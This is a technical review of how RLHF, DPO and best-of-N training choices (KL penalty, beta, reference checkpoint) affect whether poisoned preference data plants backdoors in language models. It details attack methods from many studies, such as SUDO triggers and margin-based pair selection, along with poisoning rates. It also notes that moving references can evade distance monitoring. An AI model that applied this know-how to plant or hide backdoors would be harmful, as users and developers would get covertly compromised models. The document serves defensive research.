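Exploration explains this well. After the poisoned SFT stage, the model complied with more than 90% of triggered requests, so PPO had plenty of harmful answers to reinforce. But the SFT model was also the reference model, so the same poisoning kept the KL penalty on those answers low. The low penalty could matter at a coefficient of 0.3, where the penalty in the worked example would be about 2.1 reward units, enough to cancel a moderate margin. Sanderson and colleagues kept the coefficient fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of exploration from that of the low penalty, and the penalty may have had a larger effect in their experiment than in Rando and Tramèr's.

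An attack with a more ordinary goal, making answers longer, succeeded under PPO without any poisoned SFT data. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on LLaMA-7B using the Safe-RLHF codebase. The attack flipped 5% of the preference labels, choosing pairs where the rejected response was much longer but the clean reward model gave both responses similar safety scores. The reward model scored the longer response higher in 50% of test pairs, up only from 42%. After PPO, the average answer was still 36% longer, at 86 tokens instead of 63.

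Wang and colleagues also tested a trigger, which was any question beginning with "How". The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 70% of triggered prompts and 54% of the others. A modest change in the reward model was therefore enough to change the policy, whereas Rando and Tramèr's reward model didn't change it at 4% poisoning, even though its preferences were nearly reversed. A likely reason is that language models already vary the length of their answers. PPO could find long answers from the start, and the policy didn't have to move far from the reference model to give them more often. Again, exploration and the KL penalty both predict the result.

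*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about exploration without a learned reward model. The researchers attacked reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, for example to maths problems. Safety-trained models that normally refused harmful requests sometimes complied when the researchers sampled enough responses. Rewarding compliance with plain harmful requests often strengthened the refusals instead, so they designed the poisoned prompts to draw out some harmful answers for training to reinforce. With 200 such prompts, eight responses per prompt and five epochs, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 14% to 67% in the maths setting.

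*SilentCall* (2026), which studies models that make hidden calls to external software when a trigger appears, comes closest to testing the penalty itself. It includes one reinforcement-learning run with a KL coefficient of 0.08 and another with no penalty. However, the attacker controls the training and installs the backdoor through SFT before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning did not make the trigger more reliable. Because both runs start with a working backdoor, they can't show whether a KL penalty would have kept the model from learning it.

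### Selection without an explicit penalty

Poisoned reward models can also influence a policy through a method with no KL penalty. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used best-of-32 selection, in which the policy writes 32 responses to each prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They then fine-tuned the policy on the selected responses, and ran this process three times in total.

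This method itself limits how far the policy can move. A response can win only if it is among the 32 that the policy writes, so selection can raise its probability by a factor of at most 32 (a natural logarithm of about 3.5).

The KL divergence is an average over the winning responses, so it is lower. Suppose that no two responses have the same score, and let u be the probability that a fresh response from the original policy scores below a given one. For that response to win, the other 31 must all score lower, which multiplies its probability by 32 · u³¹. Among winners, ln u averages −1/32, so

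KL = ln 32 − 31/32 ≈ 2.5 nats.

If fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of winners exactly, three rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of 32³, or 32,768, responses. The log-ratio between the new and original probabilities would then be at most 10.4, and the KL divergence would be about 9.4 nats. Real fine-tuning can give lower or higher values, because the policy is trained on one winner per prompt and has to generalise from it.

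The limit loosens with each round. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.001 can reach about 3% after one round, 64% after two and nearly 100% after three. One that starts at one in a million can reach only about 3% after three rounds. The size of the reward margin doesn't matter, because selection depends only on which response scores highest. A poisoned reward model that always slightly prefers the attacker's answer has the same effect as one that prefers it by ten points, whereas a KL penalty could block the first and let the second through.

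Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted the model to mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative tone. They added poisoned pairs amounting to 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another, and included some of the attacker's responses in the SFT data. In most experiments, one round was enough to double the frequency of the desired mentions. After three rounds, they judged 18 of 24 attacks successful, meaning that mentions rose over the rounds and appeared for at least 10% of test prompts. Ten of the 12 attacks with a positive tone reached 95% or more, while five of those with a negative tone stayed at 3% or below.

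These percentages count only the top-ranked response to each prompt, so they can overstate how often the policy mentions the entity. If the reward model always ranks a response with a mention first when at least one of the 32 has one, a policy that mentions the entity in 9% of its responses will do so in 95% of the top-ranked ones. Some policies clearly mentioned it much more often than 9% of the time. When Baumgärtner and colleagues ranked the same responses with a clean reward model, it also selected mentions of the entity once a majority of the responses contained them.

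Six attacks failed with no KL penalty in the pipeline, so a poisoned reward model can fail to change a policy for other reasons. Every attack succeeded when the SFT model already mentioned the entity in the desired tone in more than 5.3% of its responses. All but one of the successful attacks also had a reward model that preferred the poisoned response to a good ordinary one at least 82.8% of the time. Both thresholds are consistent with the idea that an attack transfers only if the policy produces the behaviour often enough and the reward model consistently favours it.

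The higher success rate at 1% poisoning still doesn't show that Rando and Tramèr's backdoor would have reached the policy if PPO had no KL penalty. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained FLAN-T5 models on different data, and they added new responses written by another language model instead of swapping the labels on existing ones. Their attack also had no trigger, so the policy could learn to mention Coca Cola everywhere. Rando and Tramèr's policy had to comply with harmful requests after "SUDO" even though the rest of its training rewarded it for refusing them.

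## Does a higher beta protect DPO from poisoned preferences?

A higher beta probably gives some protection. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower beta made a DPO-trained model more vulnerable to a backdoor, and theirs appears to be the only poisoning experiment that varied beta in DPO. DPO's loss suggests why, but it also suggests that a higher beta mainly makes the model learn a backdoor more slowly, so the protection depends on how long and how hard the developer trains it.

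### What beta does during training

For each preference pair, DPO works with a log-ratio margin, measured in nats:

m = log[policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − log[policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)].

The margin shows how far the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss on the pair is −log σ(βm), and differentiating it gives the update that the pair contributes:

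β · σ(−βm) · [gradient of log policy(chosen) − gradient of log policy(rejected)].

The bracket sets the direction of the update. The factor in front, β · σ(−βm), sets its weight, and beta enters nowhere else.

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is 0. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026), which presents an attack on models that read both images and text, points out that every pair then has the same weight, β/2. A poisoned pair therefore has five times as much weight in the first update at a beta of 0.5 as at 0.1.

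The weight falls as the margin m grows. Under the loss, σ(βm) is the probability of the recorded label, and it reaches 95% when βm is ln 19, or about 2.9. The table shows the margin needed for 95% and how much the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have risen at that margin.

| β | Weight at the start | Margin at 95% | Rise in the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 294 nats | about 10¹²⁸-fold |
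| 0.1 | 0.05 | 29 nats | about 6 trillion-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.9 nats | 361-fold |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.9 nats | 19-fold |

A margin of 29 nats can come from small shifts per token, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both responses are 100 tokens long, an average shift of about 0.15 nats per token, up in one response and down in the other, is enough.

At a beta of 0.5, a poisoned pair has lost most of its weight by the time training has raised the odds of the harmful answer 361-fold. If the reference model otherwise refuses, that increase takes the harmful answer's probability from 0.1% to about 27%, but from one in a million to less than 0.04%. At a beta of 0.1, the pair keeps substantial weight until the harmful answer is almost certain, whichever probability it started from.

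A higher beta increases a pair's weight early in training and reduces it later. For betas of 0.1 and 0.5, the weights are equal at a margin of about 5 nats. At 10 nats, the pair has eight times as much weight with the lower beta.

In practice, the early effect is probably small. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the RMSprop optimiser and Jian and Yang used AdamW, both of which divide each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Multiplying every gradient by five leaves the optimisers' steps almost unchanged, so the leading β in the weight largely cancels. The weight still declines faster at high beta. The theoretical analysis in *GREAT* leaves out this decline because it treats both β and the σ term as constant weights, which may be a reasonable simplification when estimating the influence of one extra pair on a trained model.

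The decline affects clean pairs too, which can help the attacker. Suppose 5% of pairs are poisoned, the clean pairs have reached a margin of 5 nats, and learning to refuse has pushed the poisoned pairs to −5 nats. The clean pairs' combined weight is then 11.5 times that of the poisoned pairs at a beta of 0.1, but only 1.6 times at 0.5. With a high beta, the update concentrates on what the model has not yet learned, which in this example is the backdoor. No published experiment appears to have measured how much this matters.

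### Unanimous labels

When annotators disagree about a comparison, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. If a share p of the labels favours one response, that margin is ln[p/(1 − p)]/β. With 80% agreement, this is 14 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 2.8 nats at 0.5. If the margin grows beyond that point, the dissenting labels outweigh the agreeing ones and training reduces it.

When the labels for a pair of responses are unanimous, DPO's ideal margin between them is infinite, as it is for a reward model. This holds at any positive beta, so the ideal policy never gives the rejected response, however much the reference model favoured it. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out that DPO overfits the dataset and effectively ignores the KL term when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. *Improving Attributed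 Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) says that preferences are deterministic in most cases.

Clean datasets have this problem too, since a pair often has only one label. But clean pairs resemble one another, so when annotators disagree about similar requests, their labels partly cancel in the parameters those requests share. The attacker's triggered pairs all agree with each other, and much less of their effect is cancelled, because clean pairs counteract them only to the extent that the model treats a triggered prompt like an ordinary one.

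Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target of 1/(2β). The target is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 1 nat at 0.5, and the loss penalises margins above the target even when every label agrees. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a synthetic experiment with a simple choice among options, in which DPO could overfit but IPO did not.

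### How much beta slows a backdoor

An infinite ideal margin doesn't make beta irrelevant, because no training run lasts forever. A simplified calculation gives a sense of how much beta can slow a unanimous pair. Assume that each unit of training raises the margin in proportion to the pair's weight, and that no other pairs interfere. If the optimiser cancels the leading β, the training needed to reach a margin m is proportional to

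m + (exp(βm) − 1)/β.

Plain gradient descent does not cancel that factor, so we have to divide the expression by β. The table gives the amount of training needed for a margin of 13.8 nats, which raises the harmful answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.999. Each column is scaled so that the amount at β = 0.1 equals 1.

| β | Leading β cancelled | Plain gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
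| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 1 | about 23,000 | about 2,300 |

In the first column, beta makes little difference below 0.1, because the pair reaches 13.8 nats before its weight has fallen far. As beta rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the required training increases 46-fold. Five epochs provide only 2.5 times as much training as two, so a sufficiently high beta could keep even a unanimous backdoor incomplete in a run of ordinary length. With plain gradient descent, a beta of 0.01 also slows the backdoor, because it makes every update smaller.

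The calculation probably overstates the protection at high beta. As the weights of all the pairs fall, so does an adaptive optimiser's running measure of gradient size, which makes its steps larger. A real network also shares parameters between pairs, so other poisoned pairs can raise the same margin. The learning rate also affects the protection, because doubling it in this model has the same effect as training for twice as long.

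*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* gives a more formal result for log-linear policies, a bound on the attacker's effect that falls roughly as 1/β. Flipping a label shifts that pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, and this shift stays constant throughout training. The bound comes from dividing the shift by the curvature of the loss, which scales with β² and limits how far a given shift can move the parameters.

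The curvature also includes the factor σ(βm) · (1 − σ(βm)), which approaches zero as margins grow. If the policy can move a fixed distance, raising beta improves the bound only up to a point, then makes it worse. The theorem covers flipped labels on existing pairs, so the clean and poisoned datasets contain the same features. A trigger would add a feature that the clean data lack, so the clean pairs would supply no curvature in that direction. The paper's main experiments all use a beta of 1, so they don't test how the effect changes with beta.

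### When a learned preference does not change the output

A large margin doesn't guarantee a working backdoor, because DPO can also increase the margin by making the refusal less likely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, is poorly calibrated for responses to which the reference model gives a very low probability. The log-probability of such a response can rise by 20 nats and still be too low for the response to appear.

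Two models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* learned the poisoned preferences but didn't reliably act on them. Before training, they preferred the attacker's answer on fewer than 7% of the poisoned pairs, and a single epoch of DPO reversed nearly all of those preferences. A pair can count as learned once the preference switches, but reliable output may require a much larger shift. That would explain the gap between preference and output even if beta didn't strongly restrain the models, although the experiment didn't report the size of the margins.

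Beta also has limited control over responses outside the training pairs. PPO samples responses from the policy and applies a KL penalty to them, whereas DPO evaluates log-ratios only on the responses in the dataset. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models trained with DPO on Anthropic's preference data lost accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and on two sets of maths problems. These tasks had little to do with the preference data. IPO had the same problem, but a method with a separate regularisation term kept performance steady. This suggests that the DPO loss does not reliably keep the model near its reference outside the preference data. A developer who raises beta therefore cannot assume that realised KL will fall by a corresponding amount on every kind of prompt.

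### The beta sweep under attack

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They used a rank of 8, a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0000141 for both SFT and DPO. Beta was 0.1 except in the sweep, and the main results cover two to five epochs of DPO.

They tested each model on 200 held-out prompts. A reward model trained on clean data scored the answers with and without the trigger, and the difference between the scores measured the backdoor's effect. GPT-4 also rated answers from 1 (a proper refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request).

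The epoch and beta experiments used Llama 2 7B with 4% and 5% of the pairs poisoned. The backdoor grew stronger on both measures as beta fell. Pathmanathan and colleagues say this is because a low beta gives the model more freedom to move away from its starting point. They plot the beta results but give no table of scores, and their text describes only the direction of the trend. The conference version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), makes the same statement.

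The finding that a lower beta makes DPO more vulnerable to poisoning agrees with the theory for an adaptive optimiser, in which a lower beta lets a preference pair keep its weight for longer. The theory also predicts that the effect of beta levels off at low values and becomes large at high ones. The finding is only a general trend, so it doesn't test that prediction or identify a beta at which the backdoor disappears.

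### Epochs, pair selection and the base model

With beta fixed at 0.1, other choices changed the result substantially. The table shows the backdoor's strength on the clean-reward scale after two and five epochs. A higher score means a larger difference between triggered and ordinary answers.

| Poisoned pairs | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5%, selected | 0.78 → 2.46 | 0.29 → 1.62 | 2.65 → 2.49 |
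| 1%, selected | 1.32 → 2.95 | 3.59 → 4.57 | 5.33 → 5.00 |
| 5%, random | 2.12 → 4.26 | 1.57 → 3.57 | 5.90 → 6.27 |
| 5%, selected | 4.93 → 5.80 | 6.65 → 6.85 | 6.11 → 7.23 |

With 5% of pairs poisoned at random, training for five epochs instead of two doubled the score for Llama 2 and more than doubled it for Mistral. Gemma's score was already high after two epochs and barely changed. GPT-4's ratings for Llama 2 were 2.93 after both two and five epochs, but at 4% poisoning both measures rose. More training usually strengthens the backdoor at a given beta, but how much depends on the model and the measure.

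The attack selects pairs using DPO's own margin. The attacker first trains a model on the clean data, then ranks the pairs by βm and poisons the highest-scoring ones, where the clean model agrees most strongly with the original label. At 0.5% poisoning, this produced a measurable backdoor in all three models. Random selection at the same rate left scores between −0.12 and 0.14 after five epochs, which is practically no effect.

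A likely reason is that the highest-ranked pairs contrast a clearly harmful response with a clearly harmless one, so reversing them teaches the backdoor more consistently. The reversed pairs also get nearly the maximum weight if the model has learned the clean preference and applies it to triggered prompts, because their margins are then strongly negative.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried two refinements, and neither consistently strengthened the attack. Spreading the selected pairs over different topics made little difference. Choosing among high-scoring pairs by the direction of their gradients usually weakened the attack at low poisoning rates. With 1% of the data poisoned, it cut Mistral's score after five epochs from 4.57 to 2.82.

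Choosing which pairs to poison requires much more from the attacker than poisoning at random. The attacker needs the model's weights and the clean dataset to train the first model and rank the pairs. The ranking also transfers poorly between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

With random poisoning, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO and PPO both needed about 4% to 5% poisoned data. At 10%, with beta set to 0.1 for both, they found similar backdoors. DPO had two epochs in that comparison, while PPO had one for the reward model and one for the policy. The headline comparison between DPO at 0.5% poisoning and PPO at 4% or more therefore doesn't show that DPO's beta restrains the policy less than PPO's.

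In their experiments, attacks without a trigger were much harder than attacks with one. On Mistral, even selected pairs had to make up about 25% of the data to match the effect of random flips at 50%. This fits the argument about unanimous labels well, since honest labels on similar prompts directly oppose flips that carry no trigger. But a distinctive string in the prompt may also be easier to learn for other reasons.

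The other result comes from an attempt to filter poisoned data by loss, using a Mistral model trained with 5% poisoning. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had selected them by score. A low loss means a high βm, so the model had learned those pairs more thoroughly than most clean ones. The same filter missed poisoned pairs chosen at random, which suggests that an unopposed label doesn't produce a large margin quickly unless the responses also differ in a way the model can easily learn.

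### What the sweep leaves open

The sweep covers only Llama 2 7B, but scores vary widely between base models. After two epochs with 5% random poisoning at a beta of 0.1, they ranged from 1.57 for Mistral to 5.90 for Gemma. Gemma's backdoor was already close to its highest observed level, so changing beta might have affected it differently than it affected Llama.

Pathmanathan and colleagues explain their results by saying that a lower beta lets the model move further from the reference. This is plausible, but they don't report realised KL, either overall or on triggered prompts, so we can't tell how far each model moved. A small or a large change in distance could produce the same ordering of backdoor scores.

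They also don't match the models on clean performance. A lower beta may let the model learn the honest preferences more fully. If ordinary answers become more harmless while triggered answers stay the same, the difference in clean reward between them grows and the backdoor looks stronger. The GPT-4 ratings moved in the same direction as the clean-reward scores, so this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But a developer needs to know whether a higher beta reduces the backdoor more than it reduces useful learning, and a sweep over beta alone can't show that.

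*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) tested a range of beta values without an attacker, training language models on arithmetic puzzles. It also found that DPO needed a larger beta to avoid overfitting and remain stable on puzzles like those in training. IPO was less sensitive to beta. On puzzles unlike the training ones, DPO failed to beat the SFT model even at its best beta. A higher beta can therefore limit how closely DPO fits its training data without making what the model learns more useful.

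### Newer attacks

The most recent attacks were tested with beta fixed, so they neither confirm nor contradict the sweep. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang set it to 0.1 throughout. Their attacker leaves all labels correct and makes nearly invisible changes to the images. In one task, the poisoned pairs show a green traffic light, and "green" is correctly marked as the preferred answer. The attacker alters each image so that the pair's gradient resembles that of a pair teaching the model to call a red light green. The trained model then makes this mistake on unaltered photographs, with no trigger.

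With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack on Qwen3-VL-2B succeeded on 98% of red-light images. Simply reversing labels worked about as well, at 98.5%. A beta of 0.1 therefore gave little protection against either attack. The clean dataset consisted of image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about objects, so it probably contained few pairs that directly opposed the planted answer. Clean text data similarly contain few labels that oppose a trigger.

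Extra epochs had a different effect than in Llama 2. Jian and Yang trained Qwen3-VL-2B for five epochs with 8% poisoning. In two tasks the attack was strong after two epochs and then stayed level, and in the third it peaked at two epochs and then declined moderately. They also scored how much each poisoned pair would still shift the model towards the attacker's answer. The scores fell after training in all three tasks, as expected if βm had grown and the pairs had lost weight. However, the scores also depend on the direction of the gradients, so the fall doesn't isolate beta's contribution.

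The amount of training also differed greatly at the same beta. Jian and Yang's standard two-epoch run at 2% poisoning took about 390 updates, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 0.00002. Two epochs in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments took about 5,300 updates, with smaller batches and a somewhat lower learning rate. Yet the shorter run produced a nearly complete attack, while 5% random poisoning in Llama 2 produced only a partial one. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but both outcomes occurred at a beta of 0.1.

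## Does it matter which checkpoint serves as the reference?

In theory, the choice of reference checkpoint matters a great deal. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's behavior, so it discourages the policy from learning a backdoor that the reference model lacks and from unlearning one that it has. The evidence for this is indirect, because no published poisoning experiment appears to have varied only the reference model.

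The formula for the optimal policy shows roughly how large the effect is. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which, on a triggered prompt, the poisoned reward favours the harmful answer over the refusal by 2 and the clean reward favours the refusal by 2. The last four columns give the probability of the harmful answer after ideal training.

| Reference model's probability of the harmful answer | Poisoned reward, β = 1 | Poisoned reward, β = 0.5 | Clean reward, β = 1 | Clean reward, β = 0.5 |
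| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 (clean) | 0.7% | 5% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 0.9 (poisoned) | 98.5% | 99.8% | 55% | 14% |
| 0.5 (no preference) | 88% | 98% | 12% | 2% |

A tighter penalty helps keep the backdoor out when the reference model is clean, but helps preserve it when the reference is poisoned. With a poisoned reference, even a clean reward leaves the harmful answer's probability at 55% when β is 1, compared with 14% when β is 0.5. When β is 0.1, the choice of reference hardly matters because the reward determines the outcome in every row. Dropping the reference terms from DPO has the same effect as using a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, so the last row also applies to a simple reference-free loss.

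Experiments that poison the SFT stage can't isolate the effect of the reference, because the poisoned model is usually also the policy's starting point. Starting from a poisoned model helps the attacker even without a KL penalty.

### A clean reference

A reference model trained on clean data doesn't reliably keep a backdoor out. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) kept the SFT data clean and poisoned only the preferences. One of their attacks was meant to make the model mention a chosen entity, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever the prompt ends with "What do you think?" They poisoned 3% of the pairs, trained 22 models with DPO and measured attack success as how much more often each model mentioned the entity after the trigger than a cleanly trained model did. Averaged over four entities, attack success ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 82% for Qwen-1.5-14B.

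If the reference model's probabilities determined whether an attack succeeds, entities that clean models already mention should be easier to plant, and Fu and colleagues suggest there may be such a link. The Llama-3-8B results fit this prediction fairly well. After clean training, the model mentioned Trump in 36 of 8,552 test responses and immigration in 11, and attacks planting those entities succeeded 86% and 64% of the time. It mentioned Tesla five times and Starbucks once, and those attacks succeeded only 6% and 14% of the time. But Llama-2-7B mentioned Starbucks only twice after clean training, and the Starbucks attack on it succeeded 95% of the time.

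The choice of trigger had a larger effect. Changing it from "What do you think?" to "SUDO" raised the success of the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B from 6% to 97%. A clean reference model has no obvious reason to mention Tesla more often after "SUDO", so the penalty was probably about the same in both runs. The attack more likely improved because the unusual trigger was easier to learn.

### Getting round a clean reference

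An attacker can also look for prompts to which a clean reference model already sometimes gives the wanted answer. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the model's replies with a chatbot's ordinary feedback buttons. A typical prompt tells the model to flip a coin and give a true statement on heads and a false one on tails. The attacker then upvotes the false statement.

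Hillel and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-beta, a released chat model that had already been through preference training. They trained it mainly with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad ratings instead of pairs. Like DPO, KTO compares the policy with a reference model. Zephyr included the false statement in 68% of its replies to the coin prompts. Raising that to 100% requires a KL divergence of ln(1/0.68), about 0.39 nats, compared with 6.9 nats from a starting probability of 0.001. The coin prompt avoids most of the penalty, but the attack then depends on the model repeating the false statement when someone asks an ordinary question.

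The model adopted the false claims only in some settings. With a KTO β of 0.1 and 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned, it chose false claims about invented animals 51% of the time in a two-option test, up from 5%. The rate reached 65% when the coin prompts also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. But in open-ended answers, the model returned to its original knowledge about these animals and about financial news, even with 5,000 examples and 40% poisoning. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its open-ended answers were false.

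Insecure code was easier to plant. At the standard 10% poisoning rate, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions turned off a security check on web requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it already knows how to do is easier than overriding what it knows. We would also expect this result from the KL penalty if the original model sometimes writes such code.

However, the penalty doesn't explain why the false claims failed to appear in open-ended answers. In another experiment, the attacker could write the training examples directly and paired the target questions with false answers. The model gave false answers to 93% of open-ended questions. KTO's comparison with the reference model evidently didn't prevent those answers, so the coin prompts must have failed mainly because what the model learned from them didn't generalize to open-ended questions.

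Hillel and colleagues also repeated the attack with DPO and report rates of 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open-ended answers. They call the effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51% or 65%. Both methods use a reference model, so the difference must come from something else, such as the form of the loss or how well the training settings suited it.

### A reference trained on the same poison

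Poisoned preferences can easily reach the SFT stage too, because researchers often train the SFT model on the chosen responses from the preference dataset. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, did this for their Pythia models (2.8 to 12 billion parameters), with no attacker involved. Fu and colleagues did too, but they used the chosen responses from before they poisoned the data. Their main results may therefore understate the risk to a developer who downloads one poisoned dataset and uses it for both stages.

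If poisoned SFT raises the harmful answer's probability on triggered prompts from 0.001 to 0.2, the KL penalty for switching completely to that answer falls from 6.9 nats to 1.6. PPO also starts out sampling 200 times as many harmful answers to reinforce.

Rando and Tramèr trained their SFT models on the poisoned data and used these models as the reference for PPO. They built their reward models from the same checkpoints, so poisoned SFT could have helped the attacker at three points. Their SFT data also included the helpfulness dataset, which is about the same size as the harmlessness dataset, so poisoning 5% of the harmlessness pairs poisoned only about 2.5% of the SFT examples.

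SFT alone did not produce a universal backdoor in their experiments, even at the 5% and 10% poisoning rates where the full attack worked. This suggests that their reference model gave the backdoor little protection. But their main tests generated answers by always taking the most likely next token. If they tested the SFT models the same way, they could have missed a harmful answer whose probability had risen to 0.2.

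Rando and Tramèr report that the attack also works with clean SFT data. If so, the backdoor doesn't need a poisoned reference model. They give no figures for that case, so we can't tell whether the attack needs more poisoned preference data when the reference is clean.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also included the attacker's responses in SFT, where they made up 5.1% of the examples for one dataset and 2.3% for the other. Their best-of-32 method has no KL penalty, so the poisoned SFT model mattered only as a starting point. As a defence, they propose taking the SFT and reward-model data from different sources. They support this with a test in which a clean reward model chose among the poisoned policies' responses and picked few that mentioned the attacker's entity, both after SFT and after the first round of selection.

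This is weaker evidence than a full test of the defence, because Baumgärtner and colleagues simulated only one step of a pipeline with poisoned SFT and a clean reward model. They did not train a policy on the clean reward model's choices. They also did not test the opposite case, a poisoned reward model with a clean SFT model. They infer from their 5.3% threshold that this attack would probably work only for entities the clean model already mentions often enough.

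Fu and colleagues compared the two stages more directly. They planted the same four entities through the SFT data instead of the preferences, with these average success rates:

| Model | Poisoned preferences | Poisoned SFT data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 3.6% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 81.9% | 96.7% |

Poisoning SFT was much more effective for the two models that had best resisted the preference attack. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model. SFT trains the model to reproduce the attacker's response, while DPO only trains it to favour that response over another. Moving the poison therefore changed the loss applied to it as well as the checkpoint SFT produced.

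Fu and colleagues also don't say whether they ran DPO on clean preferences after the poisoned SFT. If they did, the backdoor survived DPO with an already poisoned reference model. Otherwise, these results involve no reference model and show only that SFT plants backdoors effectively.

### Clean training from a poisoned start

A poisoned reference model should make a backdoor harder to remove later. If the reference gives the harmful answer with probability q on a triggered prompt, clean training makes the refusal equally likely only when the reward margin in its favour reaches

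β · ln[q/(1 − q)].

When q is 0.9, the required margin is 0.22 reward units at a KL coefficient (β) of 0.1 and 2.2 units at a β of 1. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, compliance was above 90% and β was 0.3, so the required margin was at least 0.66. PPO with a clean reward model still removed the behaviour, so any protection the penalty gave the backdoor was not enough to preserve it.

The formula assumes that training includes triggered prompts. Clean preference data normally doesn't include any, because honest annotators don't know the trigger. Without them, neither the reward nor the KL penalty acts directly on the backdoor, so it weakens only if changes in the model's behavior on ordinary prompts carry over to triggered ones.

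*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) tested clean preference training on a model with a different kind of planted behaviour. The attack alters the worked reasoning in a few SFT examples but leaves the questions and final answers correct. In one version, 10 altered chemistry examples out of 1,000 taught a model to recommend an invented textbook when users asked for study materials. The topic of the user's question, rather than a trigger string, activates the behaviour.

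They then trained a poisoned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 10,000 clean pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. Attack success fell from 60% to 56% after one epoch of DPO and 51% after two. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, fell from 63.8% to 61.8% and then 51.2%. The second epoch therefore lowered maths accuracy by about 11 points and attack success by only 5.

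Chaudhari and colleagues measured attack success on 100 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points and the fall from 60% to 51% could be partly due to chance. They attribute the fall to a conflict between the new preference data and the reasoning the model had learned, which they say weakened both useful and planted behaviour. In ordinary DPO, the poisoned model would also be the reference, which may have helped preserve the attack. They did not test a clean reference for comparison.

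Another of their experiments suggests that the behaviour can persist without such protection. They gave a poisoned 14-billion-parameter model three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on clean reasoning examples, with no preference loss. Attack success fell only from 81% to 80%. Clean training that has little to do with the planted behaviour may not remove it, with or without a KL penalty.

### A reference that moves

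Some methods update the reference model during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues do this in two ways in trust-region DPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference after a fixed number of steps, such as 512. A soft update blends the policy's parameters into the reference after every step, with a weight of 0.6 in many of their experiments. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also describes periodic hard resets, which replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimiser. The resets are meant to stop long reinforcement-learning runs from converging too early.

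Training in rounds can have the same effect. Lambert notes that the reference can be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* covers methods that use the model from each round as the reference for the next. None of this work tested poisoned data, so its relevance to backdoors is an inference.

When the reference model is updated after every round, small steps can add up. In the worked example, each round of ideal training at a β of 1 adds 2 to the log-odds of the harmful answer. With a fixed reference, the policy would stop changing after the first row of the table.

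| Round | Probability of harmful answer | KL from previous reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.45 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 0.03 | 6.8 |

Each of the six rounds moves the policy by at most 0.45 nats on triggered prompts, and these KL divergences sum to about 1 nat. Yet the final policy is 6.8 nats from the original reference model. For any one response, the log-ratios from successive rounds add up exactly to the log-ratio between the final policy and the original reference. But each round's KL divergence averages that round's log-ratios over the policy's current responses, so the early rounds look small because harmful answers are still rare.

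A developer who monitors only the average distance from the latest reference could easily miss this, because each step is already small and averaging over ordinary prompts dilutes it further. Measuring the distance from the original SFT model would reveal more.

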